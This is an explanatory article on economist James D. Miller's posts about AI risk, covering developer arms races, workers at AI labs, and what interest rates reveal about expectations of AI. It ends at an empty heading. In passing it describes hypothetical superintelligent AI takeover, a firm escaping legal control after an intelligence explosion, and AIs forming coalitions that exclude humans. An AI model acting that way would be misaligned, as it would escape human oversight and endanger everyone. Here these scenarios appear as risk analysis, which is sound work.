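# James D. Miller's Overcoming Bias and LessWrong posts on AI risk and markets

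## Who Miller is, what he posted, and the ideas his posts assume

James D. Miller is a professor of economics at Smith College in Massachusetts. Since the 2000s he has written about the dangers of advanced AI, mostly on the blog Overcoming Bias and the forum LessWrong. He approaches the subject as an economist, asking what the companies, armies and investors involved with AI have reason to do, and in some posts what the AI itself would have reason to do.

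Miller earned a master's degree in economics from Yale in 1989, a law degree from Stanford in 1992 and a doctorate in economics from the University of Chicago in January 1997, some months after he began teaching at Smith College. Smith's *James Miller* page lists his fields as law and economics, game theory and the economics of future technology. He teaches a course on the economics of future technology, and he mentions in a LessWrong comment that he goes through the reasons for pessimism about AI with his students there.

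His early books were a guide to game theory for business readers (2003) and a microeconomics textbook (2008). *Singularity Rising*, published in October 2012, is the one that matters for his posts. The "singularity" is the point at which minds much smarter than today's humans change the world too fast for anyone to forecast. The economist Robin Hanson reviewed an advance copy in *Miller's Singularity Rising* on Overcoming Bias. Hanson noted that Miller goes through several paths to superintelligence without saying which are likely or when, yet is confident that one of them will happen eventually. A reader who recommended the book in the LessWrong thread *Seq Rerun Billion Dollar Bots* highlighted its point that even the prospect of a singularity could be deadly, since a nuclear power that believed a rival was about to build a superintelligent AI might strike first, even if that belief was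 wrong.

### The two forums and his place on them

Overcoming Bias began in November 2006 as a group blog on the systematic mistakes people make and how to correct them. Most of it was written by Hanson, who teaches at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in early March 2009 and used his own Overcoming Bias posts as its first content. Other contributors moved with him, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog, according to the Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias* entry. LessWrong is a community forum on rationality and, increasingly, AI. Members vote posts up or down to produce a score called "karma", and votes from members with a lot of karma count for more.

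Miller was a regular on Overcoming Bias. *Misc Meta*, a housekeeping post from 10 December 2007 (Yudkowsky, 2007), listed the eight people who had made ten or more contributions, including Miller, Hanson, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

The subjects of those ten or more posts are hard to establish. The index of articles in LessWrong's *Overcoming Bias* wiki entry stops at 14 December 2006 and lists nothing by Miller. A second LessWrong account in his name has no posts, only comments that seem to date from the Overcoming Bias years. The list of academic articles in his CV includes one Overcoming Bias post, from November 2008, almost a year after Yudkowsky's count. Hanson wrote in the 2012 review that Miller "posted once here at OB", which is consistent with Yudkowsky's count if "once" means "at one time". If Hanson meant a single post, he misremembered, because Yudkowsky was counting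 at the time and Hanson was writing at least four years later.

In one exchange in the comments, Miller defended "werewolf contracts", an idea from the science fiction novel *The Golden Age*. These contracts let a person appoint a guardian who may use force to stop them from harming their own mind. Yudkowsky had asked what could entitle a past self to coerce a future one. Miller answered that his rationality varies from hour to hour, so his present self will almost certainly judge better than some of his future selves. He also argued that a guardian is better than a fixed list of rules, because nobody can write down in advance the right restriction for every situation.

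In another comment, Miller imagined two bonds, each with a 1% chance of paying $1,000 in thirty years and a 99% chance of paying nothing. One pays out if the economy has done very badly, the other if it has done tolerably well. The odds are identical, but money is worth more to people in bad times, so the bonds should sell for different prices. People therefore can't infer a probability directly from a price, which makes it harder to learn about the future from markets. His contribution on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, is an August 2007 magazine column, "Markets for Predictions".

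The post that did survive, "Billion Dollar Bots" of 22 November 2008, did so because it appeared in the middle of a long argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky over whether a single AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. On LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* page, the only other people with posts in the main sequence are Miller and Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk. MIRI reprinted the whole exchange as a book in 2013. Miller later suggested in a comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky were partly talking past each other, because Hanson meant the period just after the first computer copies of human brains and Yudkowsky meant the period around the singularity. He suggested both could be right if the gap between those periods was long enough.

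### The ideas the posts assume

*Artificial superintelligence* (ASI) is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task, including planning, persuasion and scientific research. A pocket calculator is not ASI because it far exceeds humans only at arithmetic.

An AI is *unaligned* if its goals are not those its makers or humanity would want it to have. It is like a taxi driver who is paid by the mile and takes the long way round. The driver may be very skilled but wants a longer trip than the passenger does, and more skill would only make the detours harder to spot.

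An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Permanence is the main difference between an existential catastrophe and other disasters. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed roughly a third of its people or more, but an existential catastrophe would leave no one in a position to recover.

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It would have to displace workers in most occupations, as the power loom displaced families who wove cloth by hand. A program that helps an office write letters faster would not qualify. Transformative AI need not be superintelligent or unaligned, and someone can expect it soon without expecting it to kill anybody.

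A *whole brain emulation* is a computer copy of a particular human brain that thinks as the original does. A laptop can run a 1980s console game by imitating the console's chips step by step, even if nobody remembers how the game's code works. Similarly, an emulation might think even if nobody has worked out how thinking works. In *Billion Dollar Bots*, Miller (2008) calls these copies "bots", which present-day readers may take to mean chatbots.

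The remaining terms come from economics. The *efficient market hypothesis* is the claim that asset prices already reflect all public information. For example, if a drug company announces a successful trial at nine in the morning, traders bid up its shares within minutes, and someone who reads the news at lunch is too late to profit. The hypothesis covers only public information, so a scientist who knew the result the night before could still have profited by trading on it, though illegally.

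The *real interest rate* is the interest rate adjusted for expected inflation. Suppose someone lends a friend $100 for a year at 5% and both expect prices to rise 3%. The lender gets back $105, which buys only what about $101.94 ($105 ÷ 1.03) would have bought at the start. The exact real rate is therefore 1.94%, and the usual shortcut, 5 minus 3, gives 2%. Inflation-protected US Treasury bonds rise in value with consumer prices, so their yield is already a real rate. Miller called these bonds the safest investment in one of his early comments. His argument about what markets expect from AI relies on real interest rates.

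An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. A driver who joins a motorway at rush hour pays for fuel and sits through the delay, but also slows everyone behind and doesn't take that added delay into account when deciding to drive. So more people drive at rush hour than would if they had to pay for the delay they cause. AI developers are in the same position if the danger from their systems falls mainly on people who neither own the developers' shares nor buy their products.

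Miller leans hardest on the *prisoners' dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Take two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road, each of which can hold its price or cut it, with these daily profits:

| | B holds its price | B cuts its price |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds its price** | A $500, B $500 | A $100, B $700 |
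| **A cuts its price** | A $700, B $100 | A $300, B $300 |

If B holds, A earns $700 by cutting and $500 by holding. If B cuts, A earns $300 by cutting and $100 by holding. A should cut either way, and since the table is symmetrical, so should B. They end up with $300 each when they could have had $500 each. This can happen even if neither owner is stupid or malicious and both understand the table. To avoid it, they would need some way to bind each other to holding, or different relative payoffs. In "Billion Dollar Bots", the players are the American and Chinese militaries, and cutting the price corresponds to rushing ahead without making sure that the AI is safe.

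### The AI posts, 2008 to 2026

The table lists Miller's AI posts from 2008 and from 2017 onwards. The scores and comment counts for the 2017 to 2024 posts come from his LessWrong page in March 2025. "Doomers", in two of the titles, is a half-joking name for people who think AI will probably kill everyone.

| Date | Post | Subject | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 Nov 2008 | Billion Dollar Bots | Costly early brain emulations set off an arms race | – | – |
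| 13 Feb 2017 | Allegory On AI Risk, Game Theory, and Mithril | AI development as a fable about Tolkien's precious metal | 45 | 57 |
| From 27 Sep 2021 | James_Miller's Shortform | A running thread of short notes, some on AI | 9 | 16 |
| 18 Mar 2023 | An Appeal to AI Superintelligence | Reasons for an ASI to preserve humanity | 41 | 73 |
| 23 May 2023 | Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us? | A long essay on the question in its title | 33 | 2 |
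| 2 Jan 2024 | Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors | AI risk beside the rivalry of conquerors | 14 | 2 |
| 31 Jan 2024 | Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers | Market economics beside the fear of AI catastrophe | 34 | 10 |
| 7 Nov 2024 | Quantum Immortality | What follows if observers only ever find themselves in worlds where they survive | 10 | 55 |
| Jan 2026 | Precedents for the Unprecedented | Historical analogies for thirteen ASI risks | 156 | – |
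| 2026 | Past Automation Replaced Jobs. AI Will Replace Workers. | Why AI will destroy most jobs | – | – |

A post's score is a poor guide to how many comments it drew. The fable, the appeal to a future superintelligence and the essay on quantum immortality drew 185 of the 199 comments on the posts from 2017 to 2024, excluding the shortform thread. The quantum immortality essay has the most lopsided record, with 55 comments and only 10 points. "Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?", a more conventional essay and the longest of the six, got 33 points and two comments. "Precedents for the Unprecedented" got 156 points, a figure Miller gave a little later in 2026, which is more than three times the score of any earlier post in the table.

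Miller's shortform thread has one AI argument that he did not post separately, about whether AIs able to verify one another's code could form coalitions that exclude humans. In a discussion of UFOs in the same thread, he guessed that humanity has a 75% chance of destroying itself if there are no aliens around to intervene. He called the estimate a first attempt and asked readers not to put much weight on it.

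### The dispute over AI-assisted writing

Miller wrote the two 2026 posts with help from AI. LessWrong's software automatically rejected the second, an essay on jobs, under the site's rules. Miller protested in his shortform thread that he had been writing on LessWrong since the beginning and had put considerable time into the essay. He had also used AI on "Precedents for the Unprecedented," which readers had voted up. He had disclosed the help in the jobs essay itself and argued there that if he could not use AI to improve an essay about how capable AI is, either his thesis or his claim to expertise would be in doubt.

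Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, answered that heavily AI-assisted writing is allowed if the author puts it inside an "LLM content block", a marked-off section of the post for text written with a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The software does not check text inside the block for machine writing, and the author can title the block to show co-authorship. Miller tried this, but Habryka found that he had inserted an empty block at the top and left the essay outside it. Habryka told him to start a new post because the site could not re-evaluate a rejected one. Miller replied that the process is not easy for someone who isn't a programmer. An essay on the subject later appeared among his posts.

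Another member gave two reasons for the rule. The first was "epistemic pollution", meaning that people who let a model think for them spread its mistakes. The second was that good ideas were already hard to find on the site, and LLMs had made them harder to spot because good prose was no longer some evidence of good thinking. The same member urged Miller to describe his method in detail, because otherwise most readers would skip the piece.

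Miller asked ChatGPT to describe how he works with it and posted the answer. It lists ten steps, from generating ideas through outlines, rewriting and criticism to a final polish, and describes the model as a "constrained collaborator" whose output he rejects whenever it breaks his rules. This is weak evidence of how he works, because a chatbot asked about its user's habits is likely to flatter the user. The other member accepted the description anyway and praised "Precedents for the Unprecedented" as something Miller probably could not have produced alone, but objected to the first step. The member wrote that giving a model a thesis and asking for arguments in its favour is a good way to fool yourself, since the model will supply plausible ones whether or not the thesis is true. The member thought criticism, which is sixth in Miller's list, should come right after the idea, before anyone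 writes a full draft.

The member attributed the difference to academic habit, saying that scholars behave like lawyers. Each builds the best case for a claim and trusts a rival to refute it. LessWrong asks its authors to criticize their own claims first, and to "write to inform, not to persuade".

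## Why developers race towards dangerous AI

Miller has told roughly the same story about AI races three times, with armies in 2008, dwarves in 2017 and companies in 2024. Each time, people who understand the danger keep going because if they alone stopped, they would lose a lot and nobody would be much safer.

### From one expensive emulation to an arms race

Miller wrote "Billion Dollar Bots" as an alternative to the scenario in Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom*. Hanson expected many teams to compete to build whole brain emulations and to start selling them once they cost well below the wages of the people copied. He also expected secrets to leak too often for any team to get far enough ahead to take over the world. Miller thought someone would build the first emulation long before it made commercial sense.

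Miller starts from the fact that hardware can substitute for software. An inefficient program can still work if the computer is powerful enough, so the first emulation might run on billions of dollars of hardware. It would lose money, but he expected many firms and rich individuals to accept a large loss for a sure place in the history books. They could rent the hardware instead of buying it. If 1,000 hours of running time were enough to prove that the emulation worked, a group with $300 million could rent roughly $3 billion of hardware at off-peak times.

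Miller doesn't explain the tenfold difference, but it is plausible. At his figures, the hardware's owner collects $300,000 an hour and recovers the $3 billion after 10,000 hours, or about 14 months of non-stop rental, and computers last longer than that. If the owner spreads the purchase price over three years, 1,000 hours of use costs about $114 million, which leaves $186 million of the $300 million rent for electricity, staff and profit. However, at eight off-peak hours a night, the demonstration would take 125 nights.

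Miller also guessed that the first emulation might need ten seconds to do one second of human thinking. The $300 million would then buy only 100 hours of thought, at $3 million an hour. To compete with a person who earns $30 an hour, the cost would have to fall by a factor of 100,000, which takes about 33 years if costs halve every two years. Hanson expected better software to cut costs by several factors of ten early on, and three such cuts would shorten the wait to about 13 years. On either figure, the world would know for a decade or more that cheap emulations were coming. Miller's suggestion that Hanson and Yudkowsky were describing different periods rests on this gap between the first emulation and cheap ones, and he cited "Billion Dollar Bots" as his reason for thinking the gap likely.

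The arms race begins during the gap. Miller suspected that governments would spend trillions on crash programmes like the Manhattan Project. The prize would be so large that each government would have good reason not to worry too much about whether the emulations were friendly. The American and Chinese militaries might then end up like the two petrol stations, each better off taking huge chances whatever the other did. Miller hoped for an American lead so big that China wouldn't try to win and the US could go slowly. Given China's growth rate, he doubted humanity would be so lucky.

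Hanson replied under the post that there need not be a race to win. Miller told him to ask what John von Neumann would do, since von Neumann, a founder of game theory, had advocated a first strike on the Soviet Union. A week later, in *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson argued that people can frame any new technology as a total war, and that such wars exist because people believe in them. He said that anyone who thinks emulation is different has to explain why, and that careless talk about races could help start one. Yudkowsky answered that beliefs decide the outcome only when sharing technology would keep everyone roughly level. With AI, he thought, one side could pull away even if everybody shared.

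Carl Shulman described how that could happen in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, posted the same day as Miller's piece. Once running a copy of an engineer costs less than hiring one, a project's research staff is limited only by its hardware. In his notation, knowledge grows at the rate *h* × *e*, where *h* is the amount of hardware and *e* is the number of emulated researchers each unit can run. More knowledge raises *e*, so knowledge grows faster. If a project replaced a thousand human researchers with a million copies, the work the humans did in a year would take about nine hours, ignoring diminishing returns and any experiments that can't be sped up.

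Hanson had called Shulman's fears of war paranoid, but Miller sided with Shulman. He gave the example of ten people on an island with limited food, any of whom might live longest by killing the rest. He disagreed with Shulman that the leading firm would have a financial advantage, arguing that a firm with a worse emulation could still borrow all it needed if investors expected it to profit in the end. Shulman replied that this assumes contracts are secure. Courts might be unable to enforce them against a firm that had achieved an intelligence explosion, and its creditors would then have to rely on its honour.

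### When racing pays

Miller put no numbers on his prisoners' dilemma. Suppose winning is worth 100 to either power. Each has a 50% chance of winning if both are careful or both rush, and a power that rushes alone has an 80% chance. The chance of catastrophe is 2% if both are careful, and each power that rushes adds 10 percentage points. A catastrophe would cost humanity 5,000, but each government counts only 4% of that, or 200. (Americans are about 4% of the world's people.) Each payoff is the chance of winning times 100, minus the chance of catastrophe times 200:

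| | China is careful | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | US 46, China 46 | US −4, China 56 |
| **US rushes** | US 56, China −4 | US 6, China 6 |

Rushing gains either side 10 points whatever the other does, and they end up with 6 each when they could have had 46. In general, racing pays when

added chance of winning × prize > added chance of catastrophe × total loss × share of the loss that the racer counts.

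Here the left side is 30% × 100 = 30 and the right side is 10% × 5,000 × 4% = 20, so both powers rush. The overwhelming American lead Miller hopes for would shrink the first term, which is how much rushing adds to a power's chance of winning. If it added only five points, the left side would be 5 and both powers would be careful. Hanson in effect disputed the size of the prize. If the winner can't take over the world and winning is worth only 60, the left side drops to 18 and the race stops. With the prize at 100, the race also stops if governments count more than 6% of the loss.

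A philosophy teacher disputes the whole framing in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from 2026. In the essay's model each side either builds ASI or pauses, and only the first ASI matters. With probability *q* its makers lose control of it and both sides suffer a loss *D*. Otherwise the winner gains *W* and the loser loses the same amount. If nobody builds, nothing happens. With *W* at 10 and *D* at 90, one side's payoffs are:

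| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause, 5% risk** | 0 | −14 |
| **Build, 5% risk** | 5 | −4.5 |
| **Pause, 20% risk** | 0 | −26 |
| **Build, 20% risk** | −10 | −18 |

As Miller said, at 5% risk a developer does better by building whether or not its rival builds. At 20%, building is better only if the rival also builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone, so each wants to hunt the stag if the other will. The incentive changes when (1 − *q*)*W* equals *qD*, where *q* is the risk of doom, *W* is the gain from winning and *D* is the loss from doom. This gives a threshold of *q* = *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*), which is 10% here. If doom is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1%. According to the essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both given estimates of 10% or more.

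The disagreement with Miller is narrower than the essay's title suggests. If the rival is building anyway, building too adds no danger in this model, so racing is the better choice in both accounts. They differ over what to do when the rival has stopped. Pausing still requires each side to trust the other, as in any stag hunt. At 20% risk, pausing is the better bet if the rival is at least 44% likely to pause too. At 11% risk, just over the threshold, the rival must be at least 90% likely to pause. The teacher accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part.

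A commenter objected that the prize might be as big as the loss, since the winner could use the resources of the whole reachable universe. That would raise the threshold to 50%. The commenter also thought a leader might see fast ASI as a personal escape from ageing and death. The teacher replied that government leaders mostly aren't thinking about life extension, though the heads of AI companies may be.

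Researchers disagree about which game describes the AI race. Katzke and Futerman (2025) call it a "trust dilemma", in which cooperation is preferable and strategically sound. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish racer. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a one-shot prisoners' dilemma between the US and China and finds that they end up sabotaging each other. Much of the disagreement depends on how dangerous each modeller thinks the technology is. A government that puts the risk at 2% will play a different game from one that puts it at 20%.

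### Why markets don't stop it

In *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* (2024), Miller shifts his account of the race from armies to companies. He opens with a classroom exercise adapted from Adam Smith. In it, a student who is cooking sees on television that an earthquake in an unfamiliar country has killed over 100,000 people. Distracted, the student cuts off the tip of a little finger, then phones home in distress. Miller's students admit that they would tell their mother about the finger.

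Economies work because self-interest usually serves strangers. A baker who wants more money bakes better or cheaper bread. Externalities break this link, and Miller goes through them in order of difficulty. If the bakery is noisy, the neighbours can bargain with the baker or move away. If it pollutes a whole city, there are too many people to bargain with, but a government can measure the air and set rules. Global pollution requires governments to agree with one another, and they are bad at that. The problem is worse when the harm is delayed. A homeowner will fix a roof that has ten years left because buyers would otherwise pay less for the house, but politicians get no such reward for looking ahead. AI has all of these problems, and people also disagree about whether the harm is real and when it would arrive.

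The incentive in the inequality above is bad because a company's thousand main owners, if they count only their own lives, count about one eight-millionth of the deaths in an extinction. A court can normally correct this kind of incentive by making a polluter pay afterwards, but after an extinction there is nobody left to sue. Miller concludes that competition could keep everyone working towards ASI even if they all knew they were risking extinction and would give up a good deal of income to reduce the risk. A letter that researchers at the leading companies addressed to Washington in July 2026 provides some evidence for this. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

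Miller's remedy is to let AI companies collude. Adam Smith complained that people in the same trade seldom meet without conspiring to raise prices, but a cartel also innovates less, so Miller thought one might be the lesser evil in AI. He admitted that its members could become too powerful or try to take over the world. A commenter replied that the more companies hold back, the more one of them gains by cheating. The companies face the same payoffs as the countries in the table above, and an antitrust exemption doesn't change those payoffs unless the companies can also punish cheats.

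The same commenter pointed out that governments had every reason to agree not to build nuclear weapons and still built enough to destroy each other. But governments don't let private firms trade plutonium freely, and they could control the most powerful AI chips the same way. Miller liked the comparison and said it gave him hope that governments could slow AI down if they had the will. The commenter disagreed, expecting government laboratories with unlimited money to go faster. Ordinary graphics chips, which also train AI, are too widespread to control that tightly.

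Another reader cited the Coase theorem, which says that people can bargain their way out of an externality if property rights are secure and transaction costs are low. The reader worried that an AI takeover could destroy the governments that enforce property rights. Miller said he had meant the noisy bakery as an example of the theorem, and he agreed that property rights are too weak for it to work on AI. Shulman had made a similar point to him about creditors in 2008.

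In a third objection, the reader granted that a worker who fears ASI may gain nothing by quitting, but pointed out that a chief executive controls where the firm's money goes. The reader asked why a chief executive who values survival and thinks ASI is near and would be bad keeps spending on making AI more powerful. This is a fair objection to the claim that *all* participants are trapped, since a chief executive can at least move money to safety, though shareholders and rivals limit how much.

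### The dwarf's job offer

Miller's 2017 fable is about the worker's position. In Tolkien's Middle-earth, dwarves dig for a precious metal called Mithril and wake a demon, the Balrog. Bifur turns down a mining job because he thinks the company might destroy the world, and Thorin, who is hiring, tries to change his mind.

Thorin says other dwarves will keep digging. Some don't believe in the Balrog, and others think it is centuries away or will turn out to be kind. Even a miner who believed in it would think his own pickaxe very unlikely to wake it. Cities need Mithril for defence, so leaders who care about their people will keep mining, and dwarves would cheat on any agreement to stop. Rich dwarves have just launched an "open Mithril mining initiative" to give the technology away, which seems to be a criticism of OpenAI, then a little over a year old.

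Thorin then argues on economic grounds that Bifur's refusal would delay nothing. The Mithril company hires the number of miners that maximizes its profit, so if Bifur says no, it will hire someone else. If Bifur mines gold instead, the gold company will need one fewer dwarf, and that dwarf can mine Mithril. Taking the job would at least give Bifur wages to donate to the needy or to pay a wizard to work on a long-shot spell for controlling the Balrog.

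The point about gold is sound if miners move freely between the two metals, but it doesn't apply if Bifur leaves mining altogether. The company then has one fewer candidate and must pay slightly more to attract another, and at higher pay it wants fewer miners. Suppose a 1% rise in pay attracts 1% more miners and makes companies want 1% fewer. Then each dwarf who leaves the trade reduces the number of miners by half a dwarf. If the same rise attracts 4% more miners, the reduction is a fifth of a dwarf. Thorin needs the reduction to be zero, which happens only if there is an unlimited supply of equally good miners at the current wage.

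Even a small reduction in extinction risk matters because so many lives are at stake. Suppose 10,000 AI developers together create a 10% risk of extinction, shared equally, so each adds one chance in 100,000. For a selfish developer who values their own life at $10 million, that chance costs $100, so Thorin is right about self-interest. But across eight billion people, the same chance means 80,000 expected deaths. If charity can save a life for $5,000, a developer who gives away $5 million over a career saves 1,000 people. Their job then does more good than harm only if almost 99% of their work would get done without them. Paying the wizard could change this calculation, since money spent on safety might lower the risk itself.

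One reader of Miller's fable said the Balrog might instead abolish poverty and grant immortality. Another thought the story suited fossil fuels better than AI. Others complained that an allegory built to reach a conclusion proves nothing, and Miller answered that he was a teacher and had written it to communicate his beliefs. One reader pointed out a flaw in Thorin's reasoning. Thorin talks as if each stroke brought the miners slightly closer to the Balrog, but nobody knows where it is, so every stroke carries some chance of reaching it. Someone else advised reaching young people before they choose a field, and another reader asked for a single real-life example of a field where this had worked.

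Miller repeated the replacement argument in later comments on LessWrong and added a reason to stay. Whoever replaces a worried researcher will probably be almost as good at the work and care far less about the danger. Humanity may be better off if the worried researcher is still at the lab when many employees together ask for a pause. He liked the idea of a union for AI laboratory workers, though he feared it would put salaries first.

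In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning behind today's AI, gave the opposite advice in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He concedes that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main aim of releasing the next model. He also rejects the argument that America must beat China, or one company must beat another, saying that none of them is ready to build AI safely. He quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic, describing those who stayed as almost resigned, keeping their heads down and making their own work as safe as they can.

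If that description is accurate, it is a problem for Miller's plan, which depends on those people speaking up. Some did, however. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe.

Bengio doesn't directly address the replacement argument, but he offers Bifur something better than gold mining. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to the work of LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that stays under human control, and it was short of people. Bengio therefore has an interest in the advice, but it also answers the question of where a person who leaves should go. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes a similar move to the independent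 evaluation group METR. Because Benton had been working on safety, the replacement concern is the opposite one, that Anthropic may not find someone as good to take over the work.

### Paying people to stay away

Miller suggested funding such exits on a large scale. A LessWrong member had written that they were struggling to find a job in AI safety and might have to work for an AI company instead. Miller took this as a sign that alignment, the work of giving AI the goals its makers intend, was underfunded. At a minimum, he wrote, alignment organizations should engage in "massive labor hoarding" to keep talent out of "capacity research", his term for work that makes AI more powerful.

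Another member replied that this would backfire. If people could get a safety salary by looking like someone an AI company might hire, they would train in the skills that Miller wants to keep off the market. The member said they actually expected this, based on conversations with people in the field, and preferred more support for students and independent researchers.

Miller agreed that the incentives mattered and proposed paying slightly less than each person could earn elsewhere. He also wondered how many people could become good enough at programming to contribute to capabilities work, would want to game the scheme, and had no really good alternative. Lower pay deters anyone who only wants money, because an AI company would pay them more. But the objection is about people who would never work for an AI company yet would happily learn the skills for a safety salary, and lower pay doesn't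 deter them.

The scheme is also hard to reconcile with Thorin's advice. If a company can replace anyone who turns it down, it can also replace anyone an alignment organization hires away, so the hoarding achieves nothing beyond whatever safety research the new staff do. Suppose a researcher costs $500,000 a year, a quarter of those hired would never have joined an AI company, and the companies replace half of the rest. Taking one researcher out of the race then costs about $1.3 million a year. If the companies replace four-fifths, the cost rises to about $3.3 million, and if they replace everyone, no amount of money would reduce the number of researchers in the race.

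## What interest rates, share prices and hiring can reveal about coming AI

In "Billion Dollar Bots", people expect cheap emulations for years before they arrive. A month before posting it, Miller spoke at the Singularity Summit about the effects of such expectations. According to the Kurzweil Library's summary of the talk, *Expectation of Machine Intelligence Could Change Social Behavior, Says Economist* (2008), whether or not a singularity ever comes, people who expect one will save less for retirement, and interest rates will rise. They will also spend more on safer cars and construction machinery to improve their chances of living to see it.

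Someone who buys a safer car for that reason expects the singularity to go well. In *Expecting the Future*, Miller (2023) added the opposite reason to save less, that AI may end in catastrophe. He also suggested that politicians might borrow more because they expect an AI boom, which would push interest rates up further.

### A formula for the interest rate

In January 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made a similar argument on the EA Forum, in a post called "AGI and the EMH". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, and EMH is the efficient market hypothesis.) They started from a textbook formula:

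real interest rate = impatience + *k* × growth + yearly risk of death

People want interest because they would rather have things now, because they expect to be richer later and need the money less then, and because they may not live to spend it. The number *k* is how fast an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If *k* is 1, a dollar matters half as much to someone whose income has doubled. With *k* at 1 and impatience at 1%, the formula gives:

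| What people expect | Growth | Yearly risk of death | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| An AI boom | 10% | 0% | 11% |
| AI that may kill everyone | 2% | 5% | 8% |

Expecting either good AI or deadly AI raises real interest rates. Since long-term real rates were low, the three economists concluded that the market was "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within about ten years. Either the market was right or the efficient market hypothesis was false, in which case anyone who knew better could profit by borrowing at those low rates. Their later working paper, "Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates", adds evidence from surveys of forecasters in many countries. It finds that higher expected growth does raise long-term real rates, which some recent research had disputed.

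The table assumes that people are sure of what is coming. Suppose instead that investors see a 20% chance that within thirty years everyone will be either dead or so rich that money hardly matters. A thirty-year bond then loses about 20% of its price, which adds only 0.7 percentage points to its annual interest rate. A 20% chance within ten years would add 2.2 points to the rate on a ten-year bond, which would be easier to notice. But the yield on ten-year inflation-protected Treasuries rose by about three points between 2021 and 2025, from roughly −1% to 2%, and the most likely causes are central banks' fight against inflation and heavy government borrowing. Low rates are good evidence against investors being nearly certain of transformative AI, but much weaker evidence against their giving it a one-in-five chance.

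Some commenters doubted that people who expect doom would go on a spending spree. One compared them to losing card players, who play as if the next card will be the one they need, because otherwise nothing they do matters. Another gave the example of Alice, who has $5 million to spend over 50 years and learns that there is a 50% chance the world will end in five. Her best plan is to spend about $182,000 a year for five years and $91,000 a year after that. By the commenter's measure, this leaves her less than half a percent better off than if she ignored the news and spent $100,000 every year. If she had to pay interest to move the spending forward, she probably wouldn't bother. The formula assumes she would, and adds about 14 points to the interest rate for odds like hers. If most people are like Alice, they could believe in a serious risk of extinction without moving interest rates much.

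### The cancelled factory

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, published a long reply to the three economists. Miller commented under it that the model might be wrong, a third possibility besides AI being distant or markets being foolish. If a breakthrough convinced everyone that AI would be very good at making some product in five years, firms about to borrow money for a factory to make it would cancel, because the factory would soon be obsolete. They would borrow less, so interest rates would fall. A reader who named Miller and agreed with him applied the point to students, who might not spend years learning translation or accounting. The reader also complained that many people had downvoted the comment and few had argued with it.

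Suppose the factory costs 100 and earns 15 a year. Over 20 years, at 5% interest, those earnings are worth about 187 today, so the firm should build it. If AI makes the factory worthless after five years, the factory earns only 75 and loses money even at 0% interest. It would break even only at about −9%, with the lender paying the firm to borrow. A machine that pays for itself in three years is still worth buying, so the effect is limited to investments that pay off slowly.

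AI also needs capital. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $150 billion on capital investment in 2023 and $400 billion in 2025, and most of the increase was for AI data centres. The effect on interest rates is much the same whether they borrow the money or use their profits, since profits spent on data centres can't be lent to anyone else. American businesses invest around $4 trillion a year, so firms would have to cancel about 6% of that to offset the extra $250 billion. Real interest rates were higher in 2025 than when Miller wrote, which fits the view that AI's demand for capital was the stronger force, though many other things affect rates. Miller's effect would more easily outweigh this demand if the breakthrough were in software and needed few new data centres, or if investors stopped funding data centres while other firms still feared obsolescence.

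Miller's summit talk and his factory comment push interest rates in opposite directions. They are compatible, because the first is about savers and the second is about borrowers. Suppose that at 2% interest people save 100 and firms borrow 100, and that each extra point of interest raises saving by 10 and cuts borrowing by 10. The changes in this table add up from top to bottom:

| Effect of expecting AI | Interest rate | Amount invested |
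|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 100 |
| People want to save 20 less | 3% | 90 |
| Firms also cancel factories worth 20 | 2% | 80 |
| AI companies also want 30 more | 3.5% | 95 |

In the third row, savers and firms have all changed their plans because of AI, but the interest rate is back where it started. Someone who watched only the rate would think that nobody expected anything, so the fall in investment from 100 to 80 would be the better clue.

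People might also save more, which neither of Miller's claims allows for. Those who expect AI to do most of the work, and ownership of the AI to depend on wealth, have reason to build up wealth now. But they would want assets that give them a share of the AI, so a bond might still have to pay a high rate to attract them.

### Why a price is not a probability

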